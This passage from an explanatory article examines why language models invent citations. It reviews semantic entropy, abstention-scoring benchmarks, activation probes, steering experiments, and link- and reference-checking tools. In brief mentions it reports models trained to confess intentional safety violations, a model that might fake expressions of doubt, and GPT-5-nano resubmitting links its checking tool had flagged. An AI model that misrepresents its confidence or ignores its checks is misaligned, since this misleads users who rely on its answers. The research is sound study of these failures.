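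Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it might trail by less in the larger models released since.

They also compared semantic entropy with asking the model directly, using biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Software split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer them afresh. The spread of its answers caught errors better than asking it whether each claim was likely to be true. Citations also need to be checked individually, by measuring the spread of the model's answers about one particular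 reference, because a model that knows fifty papers on a topic might name a different one each time it is asked for a citation.

Farquhar and colleagues call a wrong answer a confabulation if it is arbitrary, meaning that sampling the model again could change it. The sotorasib error fits this definition, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because the model sometimes answers correctly.

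### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have not found a much stronger signal. Among the studies Yona and colleagues review, Savage and colleagues (2025) report a best AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and Kang and colleagues (2025) report 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies. The biography results are probably the better guide to obscure references, because biographies also depend on details that few documents contain.

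Stated confidence tends to be worse than token probabilities, as it was in Kumaran's comparison. Reasoning may help. According to Yona and colleagues, Podolak and Verma (2025) and Yoon and colleagues (2025) find that models trained to reason express their confidence better. But Liu and colleagues' survey describes reasoning models that make confident errors and then reinforce them while reflecting on their answers.

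The survey finds researchers divided on whether models have useful metacognition at all. Part of the problem is that task difficulty affects measures of confidence. Psychologists correct for this with the ratio meta-d′/d′, where d′ measures how well someone tells the right answer from the wrong one, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their own right and wrong answers. A ratio well below 1 means that information that helped choose the answers isn't reaching the confidence ratings. The ratio would be a better guide to failed monitoring than AUROC alone, which can also fall because the questions got harder.

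### What post-training does to confidence

Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to make it overconfident. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which base models were well calibrated and post-training made them less so. They attribute this to standard post-training methods that concentrate probability on the most favored answers.

That doesn't have to destroy the signal. Kadavath and colleagues found that models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, post-training that rewards answers people prefer. But adjusting a single number, the temperature, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, and a value above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. In a choice between two options, a temperature of 2.5 turns a probability of 98% into 83% and one of 80% into 64%.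 The order stays the same, so if post-training changed only the scale of the scores, it harmed calibration but not discrimination.

Sharper probabilities can still weaken a consistency check, at least if nobody adjusts the temperature. Suppose a model has invented a title and names one of two likely authors, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Three sessions will all name the same person 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). If post-training shifts the probabilities to 95% and 5%, they will agree 86% of the time, so most such inventions will pass the check. The chatbots that Agrawal and colleagues tested had all gone through post-training, and the check still worked well for GPT-4. Whether it works as well for current models is an open question.

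### Errors that a model makes with certainty

Every method based on disagreement misses errors that a model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these include errors learned from false training data, such as common misconceptions. Simhi and colleagues (2025) describe a more awkward kind, in which a model is highly certain of a wrong answer even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly. Liu and colleagues report that Simhi's group found these errors consistently across models and tasks.

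These errors matter for choosing between failed recall and failed self-monitoring because they involve both. The model fails to recall the right answer even though it is in the weights, and the usual signs of doubt are missing, so self-monitoring has no obvious signal to use. If many invented references were like this, asking the model again would do little good. GPT-4 consistently attributed a nonexistent textbook to Hillier and Lieberman, which looks like the same kind of error, but in that case there was no right answer to recall.

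Such errors seem to be a minority of invented references, since 26 of the 30 titles GPT-4 invented scored 0 and only 2 scored above 0.5. But these titles come from a single model from 2023. The scores are also based on a question about authorship, so a title could score 0 even if the model would insist every time that the work exists.

### Scoring models that may abstain

The benchmark SimpleQA and its cleaned-up successor, SimpleQA Verified, record abstentions separately from errors on short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. One question is which American television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. AA-Omniscience is a similar benchmark whose main index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero.

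Such benchmarks need at least one number besides accuracy over all questions, because accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model was wrong. The second number is either the rate of wrong answers or attempted accuracy, the share of right answers among the questions the model tried. SimpleQA combines accuracy and attempted accuracy in an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The table applies these measures to the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for two models in 2025.

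| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| Attempted accuracy | 46% | 24% |
| F1 score | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Both models are more than a year old, so the table is more useful for comparing the measures than for judging current models. The cautious model's F1 score is only slightly higher, because F1 still rewards a good deal of guessing. With R right answers and A attempts on N questions, F1 equals 2R/(N + A). One more attempt raises the score on average if its chance of being right is above R/(N + A), half the current score. At an F1 of 0.30, a guess helps at any confidence above 15%. If the score is instead right answers minus wrong ones, that threshold rises to 50%.

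Yona and colleagues plot the SimpleQA Verified results of leading models. Most models rarely abstain and make many errors. The others are more accurate on the questions they attempt, but they abstain on many they would have answered correctly. No model comes close to combining high accuracy with few errors. Yona and colleagues attribute this gap to models' limited ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. But developers who tune their models for accuracy alone would produce a similar plot even if the models had better signals of their own correctness that they weren't using. Confidence scores for every question, including those on which a model abstained, would help separate these explanations.

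None of these benchmarks requires references. They also can't replace Kim and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without an invitation to say "I don't know", because an overall score doesn't show whether a model would have abstained if invited to.

### Yona and colleagues' case for metacognition

Yona and colleagues use many of these results to argue that models have gained facts but little awareness of where their knowledge ends, and that no confidence signal is likely to completely separate right answers from wrong ones.

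Besides the AUROC figures and confident errors, Yona and colleagues point to classifiers that detect falsehood from a model's activations but generalize poorly to new kinds of questions. They also cite Joglekar and colleagues (2025), who trained models to confess to misbehavior. This worked for intentional safety violations but not for hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report errors that it doesn't represent internally. That is one possible reason, but the training may also have failed to connect information in the network to the confession. They acknowledge that some researchers expect better probes to find a more general signal of truth, but they doubt that one exists for every obscure fact.

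They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and letting models express doubt. They call the goal faithful uncertainty, which means that a model's words match its internal confidence, defined as how likely it is to repeat an answer rather than give a conflicting one. A model should say "I am confident" only if it would probably give the same answer again.

Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it abstains on all of them, the user loses the 60 right answers. If it gives them all without qualification, the user gets 40 confident errors. Hedging each answer gives the user the right ones, along with a warning that any of them could be wrong. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. They think hedging accurately is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model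 only has to report its own state, not determine whether that state matches the world. In systems with search, the model could also use its confidence to decide when to look something up and how far to trust what it finds.

For citations, this would be an improvement over ChatGPT's answers to Schwartz. A lawyer who reads "I'm not sure this case exists" has a reason to look it up, which takes a minute. Yona and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the model hedging selectively. They also warn that a model could learn to imitate doubt without drawing on its internal state, for instance by hedging whenever a rare name appears.

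But a model's words can match its internal confidence and still be wrong. If GPT-4 always attributes a nonexistent textbook to Hillier and Lieberman, it would be faithful to state that attribution confidently. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to the continued expansion of models' knowledge. It isn't obvious what knowledge would help with a nonexistent textbook, short of a nearly complete catalog of real ones.

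### The reply from those who put recall first

Hedging makes a wrong answer less harmful, but better recall can replace it with a right one. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that thinking can recover roughly half of the facts that a reasoning model has encoded but can't recall directly. If a model got 25 of 100 questions wrong, had encoded the answers to 20 of those, and recovered half of them by thinking, it would have 15 errors and 85 right answers. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, a model that abstains until its error rate falls from 25% to 5% loses about 39 of its 75 right answers. Abstaining reaches a lower error rate in this comparison, but only better recall adds right answers.

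This reply also challenges the idea that a model's knowledge has a single boundary. Yona and colleagues write mainly about adding facts and about recognizing where the model's knowledge ends. Neither covers well a fact that the model has stored but can't recall when a question is worded a certain way. The high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues describe best support the failed-recall explanation. In these cases, the model could answer correctly but confidently gives a wrong answer. Faithful uncertainty would still let it sound sure, and adding the fact again might not help, because the model needs better access to what it has already stored.

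A system still needs metacognition, however, to decide when thinking is worthwhile. Yona and colleagues also cite studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations and made models worse at abstaining. The recall results concern Wikipedia facts, so they may not apply to obscure references. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for decisions in which a bankruptcy had extended the time limit for suing an airline under a particular treaty. If none existed, the only good answer was that ChatGPT knew of none.

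## What is found inside the network

Researchers look inside the network for information that could have prompted the model to express doubt, because its answers show only whether it did so.

### Probes, features and steering

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each list has 2,048 numbers. We can picture a list as a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way of changing all the numbers together, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions.

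Researchers use a linear probe to look for a property they have chosen in advance, such as whether an answer is right. They collect activations from right and wrong answers, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The probe succeeds if the sum also separates right from wrong among answers they did not use to fit the weights.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify in advance what the directions should mean. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to Qwen3-1.7B that uses 50 of its 32,768 directions at a time. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and researchers work out its meaning from the texts that activate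 it. The rebuilt activations are approximate (in Kazei's data they captured about half of the variance), so a network can hold information that no feature in the dictionary represents.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers add a multiple α of a direction d to the activations x,

x_new = x + α · d

and see whether the output changes. If it does, later layers respond to that direction.

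### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then searched sparse autoencoders for features that, across all four kinds of entity, are active on one group and inactive on the other.

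Researchers found features for both known and unknown names in the 2B model. One feature is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another is active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who doesn't exist, and on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separate the two groups are in the middle layers.

To see what these features do, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it refused without any steering. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss, but reduced refusals only slightly across the whole set. Refusals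 fell sharply when the researchers instead altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-entity direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The altered weights are better evidence than the steering. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, and adding vectors that large can disturb a network in ways its own activations never do. Altering the weights blocks a direction without adding a vector, so if refusals fall, the chat model was probably relying on that direction.

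These features also affect recall. Some of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carry facts from the name to the position where the answer starts. They attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature weakened that attention even for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature strengthened it. So the model may have refused to answer about the famous player partly because it had lost access to facts about him. One misfiring feature could also damage the object level and the meta level at once, which makes it harder to tell which failed first.

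A player also counts as "unknown" if the model has stored facts about them but can't recall any, because it then gets every question wrong. That label may be exactly the right signal for deciding whether to answer.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they drew a simplified map of which features strengthen or weaken which others, then tested the map by boosting or suppressing features. The mechanism has three steps:

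1. In any chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, because features that mark a text as a conversation between a human and an assistant activate them directly.
2. An unfamiliar name activates them further. Haiku apologizes and gives no answer when someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. (Outside the chat format, it completes the sentence with "Pickleball".)
3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

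Boosting the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

The researchers then asked Haiku for citations. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. For Andrej Karpathy, who is well known for his work on deep learning, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't co-write. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were also active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly let the "can't answer" features become more active, and eventually Haiku refused.

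The paper exists, so this citation is corrupted, not invented. But whether the model answers is determined before it produces any title, so the same mechanism could just as well allow an invented one.

The case counts as a monitoring error because the features responded to whether Karpathy's name was familiar, when Haiku needed to assess whether it could name one of his papers. The two usually go together, since training texts that mention a researcher often mention the research, but they didn't in this case. Control worked normally, in that the network acted on the assessment it had and changed course when the researchers changed that assessment. The object level failed as well, because Haiku didn't produce any paper Karpathy wrote. It is unknown whether Haiku had stored one, since nobody ran a test like the passage completions that Calderon and colleagues used.

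The researchers can't tell whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a plausible guess based on the name. They think they have found only part of it, because boosting the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They also published the cases in which their method gave a clear account, and say there were many others in which it didn't. We can't estimate from one wrong attribution what share of invented citations arises this way.

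The default also differs between models. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, and all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. The refusals nearly always opened with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The model refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got about two-thirds of them wrong. It seems to answer by default and refuse only when a question involves a recent date. A check that responds to recent dates won't stop the model from inventing a reference dated 2010.

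### When an error looks like recall

Karpathy's name and the paper are both strongly associated with deep learning. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied many errors of this kind. A model that has read about Barack Obama and Chicago in thousands of texts can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or to say wrongly that he was born there.

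In one study, researchers had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual sentences about entities in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of attention from the entity's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, meaning that it depended heavily on the name. They called the other errors unassociated.

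| | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training the model to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

The detectors ranged from useless to weak on associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, not whether its output is true. The known-entity features fit this description well.

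The result follows partly from the grouping, because an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name about as much as a correct answer does. The researchers therefore also disturbed the network at the name's activations and at the final token, and the associated errors again behaved like correct answers. The high AUROC for unassociated errors may partly reflect how well known the subjects are. Among the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 5% were correct, so a detector could do well just by recognizing obscure names.

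Associated errors are only 16% of all errors in this set, but their share varies by subject. For the most-viewed subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were of the kind that detectors miss. Invented references tend to pair prominent researchers with topics they do work on. If those references behave like the statement about Obama's birthplace, internal signals would often fail on them. That is an extrapolation from one-word completions, and it fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' finding that internal signals were the best available detectors for persistent errors.

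### Probes for right and wrong answers

A better monitor would assess the answer itself. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built an early and much-copied probe that does this for true and false statements. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed the statements to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and took the activations from five layers in the second half of each network. They trained a small classifier on the activations for statements about five topics, then tested it on statements about a sixth. Because the researchers supplied the statements, the experiment tested whether a network registers falsehood in text it reads, not in text it writes.

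Later tests found that the probe broke easily. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it fails on negated statements when trained only on affirmative ones. Training it on both kinds fixed this, even for other topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested the same kind of probe on transformed versions of the statements and concluded that what the probe detects depends on superficial resemblance.

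*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) replicated the probe on four datasets and found that a linear version does as well as the original, with AUROCs within 0.01 of each other in all 12 comparisons. Scores reached 0.998 on the easiest dataset, which consists of items like "The capital of France is Berlin", but most invented references are harder to spot than that.

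Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed models on their own answers. Their main finding was that information about correctness is concentrated at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response. The table gives AUROCs for two of their four models on trivia and mathematics.

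| | Mistral 7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral 7B, math | Llama 3 8B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model if the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The third and fourth rows matter for monitoring. Before the model writes anything, its activations moderately predict whether its answer will be right. They predict this best once the model has written the answer, which is too late to prevent an error but early enough for the model to express doubt in its next words.

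When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one of ten datasets and tested it on another, the probe rarely did better than the model's token scores alone, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, as with two sets of factual questions. They infer that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a skill.

Kazei raises a more basic worry that a probe may detect features of the question rather than self-knowledge. If a model fails most questions that mention 2025, a classifier that sees only the question can predict many of its errors, and activations that encode the year will look like self-knowledge. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that had no access to the network. On the 784 questions, the correctness probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best classifier by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise. On PopQA,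 a set of questions about entities of varying fame, balanced so that half the answers were right, the probe led by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for the larger Qwen3-4B, and 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama's probe also kept most of its advantage on other datasets without retraining, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost theirs.

Some models appear to contain much information about their own correctness, while others of similar size appear to contain very little. Kazei suspects that post-training causes the difference. Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Nobody has tested this by adding or removing that stage, and the three families differ in many other ways. The rise between the third and fourth rows of Orgad and colleagues' table is harder to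 dismiss, because the question stays the same while the probe gains information from the answer.

### Right answers the model ranks first and never writes

In *Inside-Out*, which predates *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) test whether models store more facts than they express. For each question, they collect right and wrong candidate answers and score each one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They compute K once with scores from the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer, and once with scores from a linear probe on its activations. If the probe gives the higher K, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

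One question is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The two right candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Output probabilities rank three of the eight pairs correctly, so K is 3/8, while the probe ranks all eight correctly, so K is 1.

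The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe gave a higher K than any output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

The gap was extreme in 7.2% of cases, where none of the 1,000 samples was right, yet the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. This is good evidence for failed recall, and unlike the WikiProfile results, it doesn't depend on how many questions a model has to pass. But the model didn't write the added answer, so some difference in style or format from the sampled answers could have helped the probe pick it out.

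The activations for "Volvo Buses" exist only because the researchers put those words after the question. A model writing "BMW" never computes them, so hidden knowledge should not be read as a warning that the model ignored. The probe can score "BMW" as soon as the model has written it, and that score, 0.024, is very low, so it could work as a warning. But the probe scores "Volvo Buses" at only 0.465 and "Volvo" at 0.080, so a check that rejected everything below 0.5 would also have rejected both right answers. Ranking candidates for one question is easier than deciding whether a single answer is good enough to give, and the second task is the one that matters for invented citations.

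The study also allows a rough comparison of the two failures. These are average accuracies for the three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's single most likely continuation | 21.2% |
| The probe picks from 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| The probe picks, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge picks from 1,000 samples | 44.3% |

Adding the missing answers gains 8.3 points, which measures the effect of failed recall when this probe does the checking. Replacing the probe with a perfect judge gains 20.6 points, because for many questions the samples included a right answer that the probe didn't choose. By these figures, better checking would help more than better recall. But, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a right answer that turns up once in 1,000 tries may be a lucky guess. If the fact was never stored, no signal inside the network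 could identify that guess as right.

### Readable signals and used signals

Finding a signal with a probe doesn't show that the model monitors anything. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained linear probes on a model's activations as it read responses it had not written. The probes detected unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.894, or 0.881 when the comparison was limited to responses of similar length. The activations carried this information because the model had processed the text, as any competent reader would. Whether a reference exists is harder to judge from outside than support in this study, where the reader could check the responses against documents in the prompt. Still, when a probe succeeds on the activations of the model that wrote the text, that model may likewise be representing that a claim looks odd, without this affecting what it writes.

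What Nelson and Narens call monitoring without control still requires information to reach a meta level. If no later layer responds to a direction, the researchers' classifier is the only part of the experiment that assesses the answer.

Steering separates the two cases, and Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B along both kinds of direction. Pushing 30 wrong answers along the refusal direction, with a push slightly smaller than the activations, made 97% of them open with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% went on to refuse. The rest continued into an answer. Pushing 30 refusals the other way turned most of them into wrong answers. Pushing along the correctness direction changed only a few answers, mostly the same borderline ones whichever way the push went. This model uses the refusal direction, at least to choose its first word, but there is no sign that it uses what the correctness probe detects.

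That is what a gap between monitoring and control would look like inside the network, but the correctness signal in Qwen3-1.7B is so faint that the network may have little to use. Repeating the test on Llama 3.2 3B, where the signal is strong, would be more informative. Kazei steered Llama toward and away from refusal, but the model refuses 97.5% of the questions on recent events that it can't answer, which left only 12 wrong answers.

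Training can teach a model to act on a signal in its activations that it wasn't using. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, the models refused 82% of such questions. The activations presumably distinguished those errors before training, since the detectors could identify them, but the models had answered anyway. The activations contained little such signal for associated errors.

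### What an overridden monitor would look like

Orgad and colleagues suggest that mechanisms favoring likely text may override mechanisms favoring truth. This would be a third kind of fault, besides a monitor that is misinformed and a signal that nothing reads. The monitor would register the problem, the network would normally act on it, and in the case at hand something stronger would win. To show this for an invented citation, an experiment would need to establish that:

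- a signal in the network distinguishes real references from invented ones better than the wording of the request does;
- blocking the signal makes the model decline or hedge less often in ordinary use, so that the network does rely on it;
- the signal is about as strong when the model writes the invented reference as it is when the model declines;
- weakening some competing influence, with the signal left alone, is enough to make the model decline.

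The Karpathy case fails the third condition, because the signal in Haiku indicated that the answer was known. Qwen's correctness direction fails the second. The closest candidate so far is a feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. It is active on text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. On questions that the model chose to answer, the feature was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether later parts of the network use the feature.

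The quota in a citation request is an obvious competing influence to weaken. Researchers could ask an open-weight model for exactly five references on an obscure topic, then for up to five, and record such a feature before each reference begins. If the feature rises by the same amount before the third reference under both instructions, and the model stops there only when it is allowed to, the quota overrode a working monitor. If the feature stays flat while the references turn from real to invented, there was no warning for the quota to override.

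## What happens when one failure is repaired

Repairs offer another way to compare the two explanations. If models invent citations mainly because they can't recall real ones, giving them access to sources should prevent most of the inventions. If the main fault is poor self-monitoring, a model that learns to assess its answers and report its doubts should stop presenting inventions as real, even if it learns no new facts. Researchers have tried both repairs, but they have tested the second mostly on general questions rather than citations.

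### Links from systems that search the web

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web links that ten systems with search gave in answer to 100 research questions. They looked up each broken link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and called it stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't.

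| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini search | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o search | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
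| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Deep research agents search many times and write long reports. Together, the two agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. This difference reflects Google's agent more than agents in general, because Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and OpenAI's had a lower rate than every ordinary search system except Anthropic's. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, of which about 15 were hallucinated.

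It's doubtful that the rates are lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues claim, because the archive misses many real pages, and those that have since gone offline count as hallucinated. The model may also have attached a made-up address to a real work, so a hallucinated link isn't necessarily an invented citation.

Search seems to remove most of the problem. Wu and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Rao and colleagues, found that only 40–70% of the links that models without web access gave in response to medical questions were valid. In the table above, at least 81% of each system's links worked. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ.

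A model with a search tool may not take its links from the search results. Four of OpenAI's systems gave about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Real pages often go offline, so a system that copied addresses from a search index would probably have given a few links to pages that had once existed. These systems may have written some addresses from memory. Rao and colleagues also cite Wallat and colleagues (2024), who found that for up to 57% of citations in systems with retrieved documents, the model had answered from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match.

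### Right paper, wrong page numbers

In Rao and Callison-Burch's BibTeX test, every prompt named a real paper, and the models ran a search for 97% of the entries. The share of correct fields still depended heavily on which paper the prompt named.

| Field | Highly cited, 2010–2022 | Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | Recent, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Journal or conference | 97% | 88% | 67% |
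| Volume | 90% | 83% | 57% |
| Issue number | 74% | 72% | 59% |
| DOI (a permanent identifier) | 90% | 73% | 52% |
| Pages | 93% | 75% | 41% |
| All nine fields | 93% | 82% | 65% |

The prompt included the first author, so the accuracy in that row is inflated. When the researchers required every author's surname, overall accuracy on authors fell from 91% to 80%.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely on memory even when they search, and that they often find the right paper but reconstruct its details. Models do better on famous papers, which fits the first claim. But GPT-5 got 60% of fields right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 and 35% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it can't have remembered either group, and the newer papers must have been harder to find or read. Gemini 3 Flash got 83% of fields right on recent papers, while GPT-5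 got 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 55%, so better search may close much of the gap.

The second claim is hard to verify because the companies' search tools don't show whether a citation field came from a web page or from the model's weights. For a well-known 2012 paper on social circles, Gemini gave pages 539–547 instead of 548–556. It may have recalled the paper's nine-page length from its weights and filled in a wrong starting page, or it may have copied a wrong range from a website.

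Most of the wrong fields were blank. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated and 1.0% were taken from another work. A blank could mean that the model was uncertain, or only that it usually omits issue numbers. GPT-5's use of search is clearer evidence about control. It answered 49 requests without searching, 48 of them for highly cited papers, so it seems to have had some ability to distinguish papers it could recall from those it couldn't. It was also a little overconfident, since 85% of fields were right in the entries it wrote without searching, compared with 92% for highly cited papers overall.

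### When the means to check are at hand

Rao and Callison-Burch then added clibib, a tool that takes an identifier such as a DOI and returns the publisher's record, with no language model involved in writing it. They tried it in two ways:

- GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they searched. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of the fields that had been right became wrong.
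- Software looked up the record, and a model revised its earlier entry to match. Across all three models, correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Only 0.8% of right fields became wrong.

When GPT-5 had to find a paper's identifier itself, it fixed 15% of the details it had taken from a wrong paper. It fixed 57% when the researchers' software did the search, starting from the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own records. The researchers credit the higher rate to separating the search from the revision, but having the correct identifier would explain much of the improvement.

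The models didn't always copy a good record faithfully. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a test by Szeider (2026) in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer science papers in the DBLP database. When software exported the records directly, 82.7% of entries were perfect. When the model used the database but wrote the entries itself, it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time. A model writing entries this way doesn't need to recall anything, and it can check each entry against the database record.

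Rao and colleagues' tool, urlhealth, comes closer to repairing monitoring alone. It checks whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy, but it doesn't supply a better link. Three models used it with web search on 435 questions and could revise their links and check again. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

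These drops probably overstate the effect of urlhealth. In the runs without it, the researchers took links from the search tools' source lists, so some dead links may have come from the search engine rather than the model. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question in those runs and 11 with urlhealth. The paper's breakdown of link status with urlhealth also puts 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links in the two broken categories, not 0.6%, perhaps because the breakdown includes links that the model proposed and later dropped.

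A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing, for up to 14 rounds, links that the tool had already flagged. In the end, 7.5% of the links in its final answers were broken. The tool had done the monitoring, so this was a failure of control. GPT-5-nano may have had no better links to offer, but it could have deleted the bad ones.

### Training models to report their own confidence

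Yona and colleagues proposed faithful uncertainty, which means that a model should state as much confidence as it has internally. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The model writes a confidence score for each sentence of its answer. It answers each training question several times, and the agreement among its answers provides an estimate of its internal confidence. The model is rewarded mainly for scores close to that estimate, but also for right answers, for confidence that matches its accuracy and for following the format.

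The new part concerns a judgment one level up. After each answer, the model predicts what share of its confidence scores are faithful. The training program compares that prediction, F_pred, with the measured share, F_gold:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

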